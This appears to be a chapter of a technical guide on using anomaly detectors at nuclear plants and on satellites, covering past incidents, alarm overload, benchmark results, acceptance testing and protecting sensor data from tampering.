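On 7 March 2008, the same day as the frozen screens at Turkey Point, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically. Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post* that an engineer had updated a computer on the plant's business network that collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The update was meant to synchronise data between the two. According to the article, which *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant* (Garabito) quotes at length, restarting the computer reset data on the control system, and safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water.

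The NRC notice describes a real loss of water, although that explanation makes the shutdown sound like a false alarm. The reactor lost its feedwater and shut down when the water level in the vessel reached 3 inches above the instrument's zero point. The level kept falling, to about 60 inches below zero. The top of the fuel is at about 150 inches below zero. Two backup systems started at 35 inches below zero and restored the level, but the flow from one oscillated until staff took manual control.

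Both accounts can be right if the missing data first disturbed the feedwater supply and the water level then actually fell. The notice does not confirm this, because the plant wrote it on the day of the event and listed the cause as under investigation. Krebs also reports that the company later removed the network links between the machines involved.

An operator may assume that an automatic response is harmless because false data triggered it. Someone at Hatch who knew about the software update might have concluded that the low-water signal was an artefact of the restart. When an automatic response looks unjustified, staff should first check the quantity that the response has put at risk, here the water level, and then look for the source of the bad data. The incident also shows that a computer installed for monitoring can affect a running plant if its data link works in both directions.

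### Too many alarms and too much trust

None of these incidents was a flood of false alarms. The best evidence that floods matter in this field is still the complaint of spacecraft engineers whom Kotowski and colleagues consulted. It shows what experienced engineers think, but not how often they ignore an alarm. Altered data can also cause a flood, as it did with the KOMPSAT-5 detector.

During an alarm flood, what the machines have in common is more informative than any single alarm. If 40 alarms come from machines that share a database server but no piping, power supply or workload, the server is more likely to be at fault than the machines. Silencing all 40 would still be a mistake, because one may be real. Operators can sort the alarms by the damage each machine could cause and check the worst case first.

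A detector's measured detection rate may overstate its usefulness because staff do not follow up every alarm. The share of faults a plant acts on is roughly the share the detector flags multiplied by the share of alarms staff follow up. Suppose a detector flags 70% of faults and staff follow up 90% of its alarms, so the plant acts on 63% of faults. Engineers then lower the threshold, and the detector flags 80% of faults, but the extra false alarms reduce follow-up to 60%, so the plant acts on only 48%. These numbers are invented, and real staff may be better at picking out the true alarms, but the direction of the effect is realistic. A test on archived data cannot reveal this effect because no people take part.

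Over-reliance is the opposite problem, in which people trust a quiet system and stop looking for themselves. The clearest example is the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's operators kept working without knowing that part of their monitoring had failed. Hitomi's designers made a related error years before the flight by putting too much trust in a calculated orientation. Neither case shows how often people over-trust automation, since each is a single event that investigators examined because it ended badly.

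Suppose an engineer's weekly review finds 60% of developing faults and a new detector also finds 60%, independently of her. With both checks in place, the plant misses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of faults. If she stops her review because the detector seems to work, the plant misses 40%, the same as before it bought the detector.

An operator can measure both overload and over-reliance locally. For overload, the shift log should record whether anyone independently checked each alarm, how long the check took and the result. A falling share of checked alarms is an early warning that staff no longer trust the detector. For over-reliance, a supervisor can give two groups of engineers the same weeks of archived telemetry containing known faults, one group with the detector's output and one without. If the group with the output finds fewer of the faults that the detector missed than the other group does, its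 members are relying on the detector too much. With only a handful of engineers the result will be rough, but it will be more relevant to the operator's own control room than an assumption.

### Telling the causes apart

Once an operator suspects that something is wrong, the pattern of change can narrow down the cause.

| Cause | What usually changes | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | Several related readings, in a way that makes physical sense | Inspect the machine or measure it with a separate instrument |
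| Sensor fault | One reading, while related ones stay normal | Compare a second sensor or a hand-held meter |
| Drift | The anomaly score rises over weeks or months | Confirm that the machine is healthy, then look for changes in its use, season or maintenance |
| Software error | Many unrelated readings jump or freeze at one moment | Look for a recent update or restart, and compare stored values with the instruments |
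| Manipulation | Any of the above, or nothing | Compare copies of the data from separate points on its path, and check access records and the approved model file |

One event can fit more than one category. In November 2012, a burst of network traffic locked up one of two switches in a US reactor's control system. Staff lost control of the water level in the reactor vessel and shut the reactor down by hand, according to an NRC review of digital equipment (2024). The network fault had caused a real change in the water level, which was the symptom. Warnings about such traffic storms had circulated in the industry since 2007.

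If a reaction-wheel bearing's temperature reads 34 °C when the detector predicts 30 °C, the bearing may be worn. It is also possible that the sensor reads 4 °C too high, the wheel has entered a normal but warmer phase of its life, an update has changed the formula that converts the signal into degrees, or someone has altered the reading. A normal motor current makes wear less likely, because friction should raise the current too, but the motor-current reading may also be false if it comes from the same source.

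Operators cannot tell what is happening from the readings alone in three situations. Slow wear and harmless drift can produce the same gradual rise in temperature, and operators can distinguish them only by inspecting or testing the machine. A broken sensor and a falsified one can report the same wrong value, so operators need access records, a replacement sensor or an untouched copy of the data to find the cause. If someone has concealed a fault by altering all the related channels consistently, the readings look normal and give operators no reason to investigate.

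Plant staff can usually resolve the first two by walking to the machine. A satellite team has to find a measurement that depends on a different physical effect. After Hitomi, JAXA adopted a rule that when star-tracker data are unusable, the satellite should determine its orientation from actual measurements, such as the sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels. Operators on the ground can make a similar check. If the telemetry gives a normal orientation but the panels produce half their usual power in full sunlight, one of the two readings is wrong.

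Engineers can also change how the equipment is running and check whether the readings respond. If they slow the wheel within its normal range, a working temperature sensor should show gradual cooling, while a stuck value or an old recording will not. The test is less conclusive if someone can alter the data as they arrive, and engineers should not try it on equipment that may be close to failure.

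For a satellite, the most independent evidence may come from outside the mission. Telescopes in Japan found that Hitomi's brightness repeated every 5.22 seconds, a sign of rapid spinning. JAXA had hoped to recover the satellite because it seemed to have sent three radio signals after the break-up, but their frequencies showed that they came from somewhere else.

### The order of response

The following order is a practical judgement based on these incidents, and a site's own emergency procedures take precedence over it.

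1. **Make the equipment safe.** Choose an action that is safe whether the reading is true or false. If a standby pump is ready, switching to it costs little even if the alarm turns out to be wrong. Leave the protection system and fault protection active unless their own procedures call for something else. On a satellite, the team should know beforehand that the settings for its safe mode work. JAXA's new rule is to use settings verified before launch, or to test any others in a simulator before sending them.

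2. **Compare independent measurements.** Start with the quantity that could do the most damage, such as water level, bearing temperature or battery charge. Two screens that read the same database count as one measurement. If the sources disagree and nobody can tell which is right, act on the more dangerous of the two readings until someone can.

3. **Preserve the data.** Save the original readings, anomaly scores, thresholds, model file, alarm history, commands and access logs before anyone restarts or reinstalls a computer. The worm at Davis-Besse existed only in the server's working memory, so switching the server off removed it. That was a quick cure, but a restart can also destroy the only trace of what happened. If the equipment needs the computer back at once, the restart comes first and the staff write down the time and what was on the screen.

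4. **Fall back to limit alarms and manual checks.** Mark the detector's output as "no result", as in the statement of permitted use, and bring back every test or inspection that it had replaced. Someone has to own each manual check and know how often to do it. Limit alarms are a sound fallback only if they receive trustworthy readings. If the suspect data come from the database, alarms that use the same database are suspect too, and staff should read the instruments directly.

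5. **Investigate.** Equipment engineers and security staff should work on the case together from the start, since either group alone tends to find the kind of cause it knows. The investigators should look for other machines with the same weakness. After the worm, Davis-Besse documented all external connections to its network and put a firewall between the plant and company networks. Nobody should retrain the detector on data from the incident until the cause is known, and putting it back into service is a separate decision.

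Hitomi shows that these steps also need specific people assigned to them. The control team had seen unexplained star-tracker behaviour repeatedly since launch but had not properly reported it to the agency's safety staff. Deciding in advance who must be called, and at which reading, might take fifteen minutes. A satellite team should write this into the plan for each ground contact, because a contact like Hitomi's lasts 12 or 13 minutes, which is too short to work out the procedure.

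### How long manual operation can last

A fallback also has to last long enough. One figure quoted in discussions of industrial cybersecurity is that only 15% of survey respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. It is usually credited to SANS Institute, a US organisation that trains security specialists, but a non-exhaustive search of SANS's public pages did not find it. The survey year, exact question and number of respondents remain unconfirmed, so the figure is unsuitable for a safety case as it stands.

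The SANS Institute has published a different result that is easy to confuse with this one. In its 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their industrial engineering systems in reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. The two figures could both be true, because a crew may have rehearsed a plan for an afternoon without having enough people to run three shifts a day by hand for a week.

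The length of real incidents suggests that two days is a modest target. The *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (SANS Institute, 2025) covered more than 330 industrial security professionals in energy, manufacturing, chemicals, transport and other sectors. It found that 22% of organisations reported an incident in the past year, and 40% of the incidents disrupted operations. Organisations contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours, but nearly a fifth took more than a month to repair fully. The respondents chose to take part, and the headline figures do not give separate results for power plants or satellites. A system that took a month to repair was also not necessarily without automatic control for that long.

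*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by the OT Cyber Coalition, a US industry group, argues that the ability to keep operating during a disruption should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, so it is evidence of concern in the industry but does not measure how long any plant could keep operating.

Losing an anomaly detector is a much smaller problem than losing automatic control. A plant without its detector still has its controllers, limit alarms and protection system. The extra work is mainly inspection, which staff can estimate in advance. If the detector covers 60 pumps and a manual vibration check takes 15 minutes, one round takes 15 hours of labour. Weekly rounds would need about two working days a week, which most maintenance departments could spare for a while. Daily rounds would need two people full-time, seven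 days a week. If the plant doesn't have them, staff have to decide beforehand which pumps to check daily. A practice week with the detector switched off would show whether the estimate is right and whether staff still know how to do the checks.

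## Testing a detector before relying on it

Before anyone relies on the detector, the operator has to measure how many faults it misses while it is running, which a practice week of manual checks does not show. The operator starts by setting a limit on false alarms, because any detector can reach a high detection rate if staff accept enough of them.

### False alarms per day and per fault

A detector that decides once every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it wrongly flags about three of them, and at 1% about 29. Blakely makes this conversion for his own tests and leaves each site to decide how many false flags a day it can tolerate.

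Three a day sounds manageable, but real faults are much rarer. Suppose the equipment has one real event a month:

false flags per real event = false-positive rate × decisions between events = 0.001 × 86,400 ≈ 86.

At 1% the figure is 864. The formula doesn't include the detection rate, so even a detector that never misses a fault produces 86 false flags for each real event. An engineer who has correctly dismissed 86 flags in a row may well dismiss the next one too.

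A flag is a single decision, but staff respond to alarms, each of which may group several neighbouring flags. If false flags come in runs of ten, the 86 flags make about nine alarms a month. A real event that lasts two hours can produce 240 flags, which also appear as one alarm, so the ratio of false alarms to real ones improves to about nine to one. If the false flags come singly, the ratio stays at 86 to one. Merging all flags from the same day would limit staff to one alarm a day, but it could hide a real fault behind a false alarm from that morning.

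The number of false flags also depends on how often each detector produces a score and how many detectors there are. One of the neural networks in Blakely's comparison produces about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each reading. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise one false flag a week instead of three a day. If a plant has a separate model for each of 60 pumps, keeping the total to three false flags a day means each model can raise only one every 20 days. For a model that scores every reading, that is a false-positive rate of about 0.0017%.

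The operator should therefore state the budget as alarms per day for the whole control room, write down the rule that groups flags into alarms, and use both to calculate a false-positive rate for each model.

### Eleven detectors at a 0.1% budget

Few published tests report detection at a fixed false-positive rate. Blakely's October 2026 preprint does, mainly at 0.1%, and he chose the rate before he saw any results. He compared 11 detectors on two processes. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 53 channels that researchers have used as a test case since the 1990s. The other is a real test loop with 143 channels that uses liquid sodium, a coolant for some reactor designs.

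Four of the detectors are classical methods such as PCA, and two are neural networks, an autoencoder and a forecaster. Another two check for broken statistical relations between channels. The remaining three are causal methods and estimate which channels affect others.

Blakely took recordings of normal operation, altered copies of them and compared the scores for each altered stretch with those for the original. He used nine kinds of disturbance derived from an STPA of the sodium facility. The simulator lacks the equipment for two of them.

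Each disturbance has four severity tiers. At tier 1, the altered values stay where the process normally runs. At tier 2, they often go well beyond that but stay within the channel's allowed range. At tier 3, they are concentrated at the ends of the allowed range, and at tier 4 they extend past it. Blakely reports mainly tier 2, where the changes are substantial but don't trigger a limit alarm.

The table gives detection rates at tier 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for the best detector in each family.

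| What was altered | Real loop, classical | Real loop, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow readings oscillate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes, as an operator might make | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| A control loop moves towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related readings shift together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
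| Sensors become less precise and noisier | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Earlier readings replace current ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A sensor drifts and drops out at times | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best classical method's detection rate for the flow oscillation fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the real loop. The neural networks did worse on the real loop for five of the seven disturbances and never flagged more than 12% of the altered readings there.

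The classical results look better than any single detector's would, because the best method may differ from row to row and an operator who buys one detector cannot change it to suit the attack. The classical family also had four methods, while the neural family had only two. Still, at least one classical method kept its perfect score on five of the six disturbances that the family had caught in simulation, so the drop was mostly in the neural methods' scores.

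The rates are per reading, so an event that lasts for many readings can be flagged more than once. If the flow oscillated for an hour, a detection rate of 0.06 would give about seven flags out of 120 readings, while false flags at this budget would average about one in eight hours. An attentive engineer might notice the cluster. No detector in the table flagged the replayed readings on either process, probably because each reading was normal when the sensor recorded it and, during steady operation, still looks normal an hour later. Detectors did find replayed readings in Kravchik and Shabtai's simulated water network, but the attackers there had left related readings unchanged.

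What a detector measures can matter more than how complex it is. Change-point detection, a classical method, scores how quickly readings change. When Blakely shifted related readings by a constant amount, the differences between neighbouring readings stayed the same, and on the real loop the method did no better than chance. It rated sensors stuck at a fixed value as less suspicious than healthy ones, because a stuck reading has no noise. PCA separated the same stuck sensors from normal data perfectly. Averaging over all disturbances would hide both results.

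Limit alarms detected almost nothing at the reported tier. On the real loop, their median detection rate over eight disturbances was zero up to tier 3 and 0.109 at tier 4, and they raised no false alarms. The tier 2 result follows largely from the design, but the low rate at tier 4 means that even severe disturbances often fail to trigger the limit alarm.

#### What limits these results

The disturbances do not adapt to the detector, so the detection rates do not measure how well it would catch an attacker who first tests changes against it. Both processes ran steadily. Of 2,796 labelled segments from the sodium loop, 96.4% were steady and none was a start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects that neural networks might do better in a plant that often changes state, but he cannot test this with his data.

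He also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data. A model tends to fit its training data better than new data, so the same threshold could give more than three false flags a day in service. He did not measure the difference. The altered recordings also lack any response from the plant's controllers, which might make a disturbance easier or harder to find.

One process is real and the other simulated, but they also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot measure how much of the drop is due to simulation. Blakely has submitted the paper to a journal. He used generative AI for much of the code and text, and says he reviewed all of it and regenerated every number with the analysis code.

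A poor estimate of the detection rate might still help an operator choose between detectors. At 0.1%, the ranking of ten detectors on the simulator partly agreed with their ranking on the real loop, with about 22% of the pairs in the opposite order. Blakely claims a positive association but does not claim that it is statistically significant. The rankings varied more between disturbances on one process than between the two processes, so a detector that does well against drift may do badly against an oscillation in the same plant.

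### Simulated and real plants compared

Ordinary faults show a similar gap. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the simulated process Blakely used and on recordings from a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant had 34 sensors and actuators and processed water, a butanol mixture and a fuel-like compound called OME. Its faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator mistakes, some of which the team caused on purpose.

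| Data | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated process | 0.859 | 0.911 |
| Real plant, OME | 0.629 | 0.718 |
| Real plant, butanol | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| Real plant, water | 0.428 | 0.531 |

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. Simulated faults often start as a sudden step, whereas real ones build up gradually. Real sensors are 5 to 20 times as noisy as simulated ones. Controllers also compensate for a fault, which hides it in the readings they are meant to hold steady. For instance, if a feedwater pump in a power plant weakens, a controller could keep the steam generator's water level normal by opening a valve further. The fault would then show in the valve position but not in the water level. The team therefore recommends giving the detector the controllers' outputs as well.

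Even an F1 of 0.5 may mean very little. In the butanol test data, 41% of the time steps are abnormal, so a detector that flags every step would have an ordinary F1 of 0.58, which is better than the average of the 30 detectors. The comparison is only approximate because the team used a version of F1 based on overlapping time intervals. Still, an operator with one fault a month cannot work out the number of false alarms from such a score. High scores on the simulator are also suspect. Hartung and colleagues cite earlier work in which an untrained network reached an F1 above 0.93 on it, higher than any trained detector in their own comparison.

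The ranking of detectors also depended on the data and the measure used. In the team's detailed results, *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), one forecasting network ranked first of 30 on both butanol and water but 28th on OME and on the simulator. On the OME data, another network ranked 29th by F1 but first by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds.

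Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning beats classical methods on real data, but their figures support this only weakly. They compare an average F1 of 0.624 for deep learning with 0.562 for classical methods. The first average is calculated using the best network for each data set, while the second is calculated using one classical method throughout. The best single network averages 0.590. That classical method ties for first place when methods are ranked by the area under the precision-recall curve.

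Blakely found that neural methods performed worst on his real loop, but he tested only two neural networks. He also kept one configuration for both processes, while Hartung's team tuned each method, and the two studies used different faults and measures. Neither result is enough for an operator to decide which family of methods to buy. Both studies found that a detector's score on a simulator is a poor estimate of its performance on real equipment.

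More real data are becoming available. *NoBOOM*, a 2025 collection, contains labelled recordings from laboratory and pilot plants and from a running process at the chemical company BASF. All of this evidence comes from chemical plants and a test loop, so a power plant still has to test a detector on its own recordings.

### Test data for satellites

Satellite operators have better public data, although most of it covers only a few missions. ESA's benchmark uses telemetry from two missions, with about 775 million data points each. Kotowski and colleagues left out a third mission because its data had many gaps and its few anomalies were easy to find.

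Kotowski and colleagues labelled the telemetry in several rounds. They first marked the anomalies that engineers had reported. Algorithms then flagged more outliers, most of which the engineers recognised as planned manoeuvres or other expected events. The team therefore labels four kinds of event: anomalies, rare nominal events, communication gaps and invalid segments, in which the telemetry breaks the mission's validity rules. A reset is a rare nominal event if it was commanded and an anomaly otherwise. Each channel has its own labels, because one anomaly can affect channels in different ways.

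The benchmark's main score counts an event as found if the detector flags any part of it, since any overlap is enough to start an investigation. With P for precision and R for the share of events found, the score is

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

This gives precision more weight than recall, in line with the engineers' complaint about false alarms. P also includes a correction, the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged. Without this correction, a detector that raised a single flag lasting the whole mission could earn a perfect score instead of zero, because the flag would touch every anomaly.

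The first results depend heavily on the number of channels. The pruned Telemanom in the table is a version of NASA's forecasting detector that discards weaker detections. An isolation forest flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest.

| Test | Detector | Precision | Events found | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, six channels | Pruned Telemanom | 0.999 | 42% | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Pruned Telemanom | 0.050 | 87% | 0.061 |
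| Mission 2, eleven channels | Isolation forest on time windows | 0.951 | 94% | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Isolation forest on time windows | 0.034 | 75% | 0.042 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Fixed rule at five standard deviations | 0.203 | 97% | 0.241 |

A precision of 0.050 means about 19 false alarms for every correct one. The full set contains more events than the small one, so the rows are not directly comparable. But Telemanom's precision on the small set was still much lower when the team trained it on all channels than when they trained it on the small set alone. More channels create more chances for a false alarm, and an error in one can spread to others through the model. The on-board detectors of Goetze and colleagues also used a small group of channels from this benchmark, so their high precision may not hold for a whole satellite.

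The score of 0.949 on Mission 2 overstates how well the detector finds anomalies. That mission's records contain 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events, and the score counts both. The detector mostly found planned events, many of which cause large, sudden changes. No algorithm could accurately pick out the nine anomalies in the test data. An operator should therefore ask for separate results on anomalies. On Mission 1, the pruned Telemanom scored an encouraging 0.968 for anomalies alone on six channels. The team mostly used default settings and did not tune the detectors, so all of these results are starting points.

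*The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller data set from ESA's OPS-SAT satellite. It contains 2,123 short pieces of telemetry from nine channels that measured magnetic fields and light. Three spacecraft engineers made a first selection of anomalies, two machine-learning experts refined it, and the engineers reviewed the result. About 20% of the pieces are abnormal.

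The best of 30 methods, a neural network, had a precision of 0.963 and found 93% of the abnormal pieces. But it learned from labelled anomalies, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector. The highest-ranked method that learned without labels had a precision of 0.985 but found only 57.5% of them.

The precision figures apply only where a fifth of the data is abnormal. The best network wrongly flagged 4 of 416 normal pieces, a false-positive rate of almost 1%. If only one piece in a thousand were abnormal in routine operation, the same network would correctly flag about 93 pieces out of 100,000 and wrongly flag about 960, so its precision would fall from 96% to 9%. Ruszczak and colleagues also divided the data at random, so a test piece may come from the same period as a training piece. This makes the test easier than detecting anomalies in next month's telemetry.

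For years, researchers used two older NASA data sets, from the SMAP satellite and the Mars Science Laboratory rover, which together contain 105 labelled anomalies. Ruszczak and colleagues report a recent consensus that these sets should not be used as benchmarks. The anomalies are unrealistically dense and often trivial, some labels are wrong, and the recorded commands have no meaningful relation to the measurements. Tariq and colleagues' MTAD-GAT results come from these sets.

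The score adjustment that credits a detector with finding a whole abnormal stretch after one correct flag made the problem worse. If a stretch has 100 readings, a program that flags 5% of readings at random has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of them. Its detection rate would seem nearly perfect, but at one decision every 30 seconds it would raise 144 false flags a day.

### The largest deviation that raises no alarm

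Blakely mentions, but did not test, a stronger attacker who does as much harm as possible while keeping the anomaly score below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker would always be zero, so a more useful measure is the largest deviation that raises no alarm.

A detector that quickly finds every fault of a given size may still miss a falsified reading that is off by the same amount. Suppose a temperature reading varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the alarm threshold is 1.5 °C. An attacker could hold a falsified reading 1.5 °C from its expected value indefinitely without triggering an alarm. With a real 1.5 °C fault, noise would push about half of the readings over the threshold, and the detector would probably flag one within a few minutes.

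If the noise follows a normal distribution, the operator can calculate how many more false alarms a tighter threshold would cause. The counts again assume one decision every 30 seconds.

| Threshold and largest undetected deviation | False-positive rate | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 °C | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1.5 °C | 0.27% | 8 |
| 1.29 °C | 1% | 29 |
| 1.0 °C | 4.6% | 131 |

Tightening the threshold from 1.5 °C to 1.0 °C reduces how far an attacker can shift a reading undetected by a third, but multiplies the false flags by about 17. Real errors often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so an operator should count the false flags on recorded data before relying on such a table.

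Reducing the noise works better. If a more precise sensor or a better model halves the standard deviation from 0.5 °C to 0.25 °C, a threshold of 0.75 °C still gives eight false flags a day. Averaging ten independent readings instead would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 °C to about 0.16 °C. With one decision every five minutes, a threshold of 0.47 °C would then give less than one false flag a day. But the detector would react more slowly, and averaging would not remove an error in the model.

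Whether an error of 1.5 °C is acceptable depends on how the reading is used. If a controller acts on it, the equipment could run 1.5 °C hotter than intended. That would hardly matter with a safety margin of 20 °C, but it would exceed a margin of 1 °C.

If someone hides a fault by reporting exactly the expected temperature, the threshold gives no protection, because the score is zero however hot the bearing is. The operator then has to work out how much damage can stay hidden before another, unaltered reading, such as a reaction wheel's motor current, reveals it. If the current triggers an alarm once friction is high enough to warm the bearing by 4 °C, a false temperature can hide at most about 4 °C of heating. The operator should repeat the calculation for each point in the data path where someone could alter readings, assuming that everything passing through that point may be false.

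### An acceptance test

The steps below begin with the tests that take the least staff time, so that a poor detector fails early. If a step alters data, engineers should work on copies of recordings and leave the running equipment alone.

1. Write down the pass marks before anyone sees a result. The statement of permitted use names the faults to find. Add how soon the detector must find them, the alarm budget and the largest undetected deviation that the equipment can tolerate.

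2. Freeze the model, the threshold and the rule that groups flags, and test on recordings made after the training data end. Check that the detector never uses readings from later than the moment it is judging, because it will not have them in service.

3. Count false alarms on normal data, including every season, start-up or manoeuvre that the permitted use covers. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the detector needs about 3,000 independent decisions without a false flag. At one every 30 seconds that takes about a day. But neighbouring readings resemble each other, and if only one an hour is truly independent, the test needs 125 days of data. If the detector exceeds the budget, raise the threshold and repeat the count on fresh data.

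4. Run the existing limit alarms and a simple statistical model such as PCA on the same recordings with the same budget. If the learned detector finds no more than they do, use the simpler method.

5. Play back recorded faults, count how many the detector finds and note the delay for each. A small number of faults proves little. In the earlier example of a standby pump, the detector had to find 87.5% of faults to replace most of the quarterly tests. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to find 23 relevant faults out of 23. Few plants have that many on record for one type of pump, so the detector may be useful as advice long before anyone can justify dropping a test.

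6. Alter copies of normal recordings in several ways and at several sizes. Include drift, stuck values, replayed readings and random noise, and report each kind separately. If training involves chance, train the model at least five times. In Blakely's tests the autoencoder's results varied noticeably between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

7. Work out the largest undetected deviation and the most damage that a false reading could hide, for every point where someone could alter the data. Compare both with the safety margin. If either is too large, add an independent measurement or restrict what the alarm may influence.

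8. Feed the detector missing data, a stopped clock and the effects of a computer restart. It should display "no result" each time. A detector that shows a healthy machine when it has no data fails the whole test, whatever its other scores.

9. Run the detector on live data for several months while all existing checks continue. Staff should investigate its alarms and record how long each takes, but no test or inspection may depend on the result. With one real event a month on average, a three-month trial has about a 5% chance of containing none, so a quiet trial says more about false alarms than about missed faults.

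10. Approve the detector only for the equipment, operating conditions and use that it passed. If it failed on start-ups, for instance, the display should show "no result" during start-ups. Keep the recordings and pass marks, because the next version of the model will need the same tests.

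## Limiting the harm a deceived detector can do

An acceptance test may show that a false reading could hide more damage than the equipment can tolerate. The operator can then try to make the detector harder to deceive, or arrange the plant or satellite so that a deceived detector does less harm. Limiting the harm should come first, because it works even when the detector is completely wrong. The operator should therefore set up independent protection first, then protect the data, and only then add detectors or change the model.

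### Protection that does not use the detector

A feedwater pump might have a fixed rule that stops it when a bearing reaches 90 °C. The rule protects the pump from a deceived detector only if it uses a separate sensor, cable and computer, and nobody can change the limit from the machine that runs the detector.

Engineers can easily check that the computers are separate and overlook a shared sensor. Suppose a plant runs a learned detector on an office server and the shutdown rule in a controller beside the pump. The two systems come from different companies and use separate networks, but both take the bearing temperature from the same sensor. If that sensor has come loose and reads 60 °C whatever the bearing's actual temperature, neither system responds when the bearing reaches 95 °C.

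Invented figures show how much the shared sensor matters. Suppose the detector and the shutdown rule each fail to respond to 1% of overheating events. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of events, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each one's failures come from the shared sensor. With p for the failure rate and β for the shared fraction,

both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.002 + 0.000064 ≈ 0.2%.

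That is one event in about 480, or roughly 20 times as many. A better model would hardly help, because the shared sensor alone accounts for 0.2% of events. A second sensor would remove most of that. These figures don't apply to attacks, since an attacker who controls the shared sensor can keep both safeguards from triggering every time.

Plant engineers should look for other shared parts, such as a power supply, a clock or the formula that converts a signal into degrees. Calibrating two sensors with the same faulty meter also makes them fail together. On a satellite, where a second sensor adds mass and wiring, fault protection can monitor a different quantity instead. It might stop a reaction wheel when the motor current passes a fixed limit, because friction raises the current as well as the temperature.

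The main US government advice on this subject is *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Zero trust means trusting nobody merely for being inside the network and assuming that an intruder is already there. The agencies recommend separating control systems from safety systems, so that someone who reaches the controls cannot also disable the shutdown. Their list of malware built for industrial systems includes Trisis, which targeted safety systems.

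If staff detect an intruder on the safety network, CISA suggests that shutting down early can limit the damage to a financial loss. If the intruder is on a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may choose to keep running. The distinction makes sense because a plant can tolerate many other failures only while its protection systems work.

The protection system should not accept any output from the detector that could raise a limit, delay a shutdown or mark a sensor as faulty. Anomaly detectors often find bad instruments, but if the protection system ignores any sensor the detector calls faulty, anyone who can deceive the detector can remove that sensor from the protection system.

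Independent protection acts late, so a worn bearing can still ruin a pump that an earlier alarm would have saved. It also cannot compensate for a standby safety pump that fails to start. Periodic testing is the independent safeguard for that failure.

### Protecting the data on the way to the detector

Digital signing lets a computer check where a reading came from. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and sends the code with it. Someone who changes 38 °C to 31 °C on the way cannot produce a matching code without the key, so the receiver can reject the message.

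According to CISA, most operational technology networks use neither authentication nor encryption. The agencies generally prioritize signing over encryption because encryption can delay time-critical messages. Key problems are also less disruptive when messages are signed but not encrypted, since equipment can still read them and keep running if a certificate expires. For older equipment that cannot sign, they suggest a gateway that wraps its messages in a protected tunnel. The gateway should sit close to the device because the link between them stays unprotected.

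The signed part of the message has to include the time or a number that increases with each message. Otherwise someone could resend yesterday's reading with its valid code. This check is valuable because no detector in Blakely's main comparison flagged replayed readings.

A one-way gateway does not protect the office side's copy of the data from tampering. A plant can detect changes to that copy by signing readings before they leave the plant network and checking the signatures whenever the detector uses the readings. It can also run the detector inside the plant network and send out only the results, but staff then need a safe way to bring in new model files.

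CISA recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points in controllers. If a detector follows the same rule, one program may write vibration readings to the database and the detector may only read them. The detector's account needs permission to write scores and alarms, but not to change thresholds or the approved model file.

CISA strongly recommends routing all suppliers' remote sessions through a single, hardened entry computer, which should require a second proof of identity and may record the sessions. Many operators also open supplier access only during agreed maintenance periods. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate advises operators to assume that a contractor's laptop is already compromised and to keep the ability to end a session immediately.

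These controls protect against a stranger who uses a supplier's account, but they do little about a fault in the supplier's product. A list of the product's software components would help, though CISA notes that older industrial products rarely have one. The agencies also insist on emergency access, because a security rule that keeps an operator away from a pump during an accident would be a hazard.

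The National Security Agency published its own zero-trust advice in October 2026, mainly for defence networks. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports the agency's warning that old equipment may not support the usual controls. Many plants will therefore have to protect the network around devices they cannot secure directly.

#### Why a valid signature can accompany a false reading

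A signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not whether the reading is correct. If a temperature sensor has come loose and measures the surrounding air, its reading of 31 °C still reaches the detector with a valid signature.

| Where the reading becomes false | Does checking the signature reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | No | A second instrument, or a related quantity such as motor current |
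| In the conversion to degrees, before signing | No | A comparison of the formula with the approved version |
| Between the controller and the database | Yes | A comparison with the controller's own value |
| In the training archive | Yes, if the archive keeps the signatures | A protected second copy |
| When someone resends an old reading | Only if the signed part includes the time or a number | A deliberate small change in how the machine runs |

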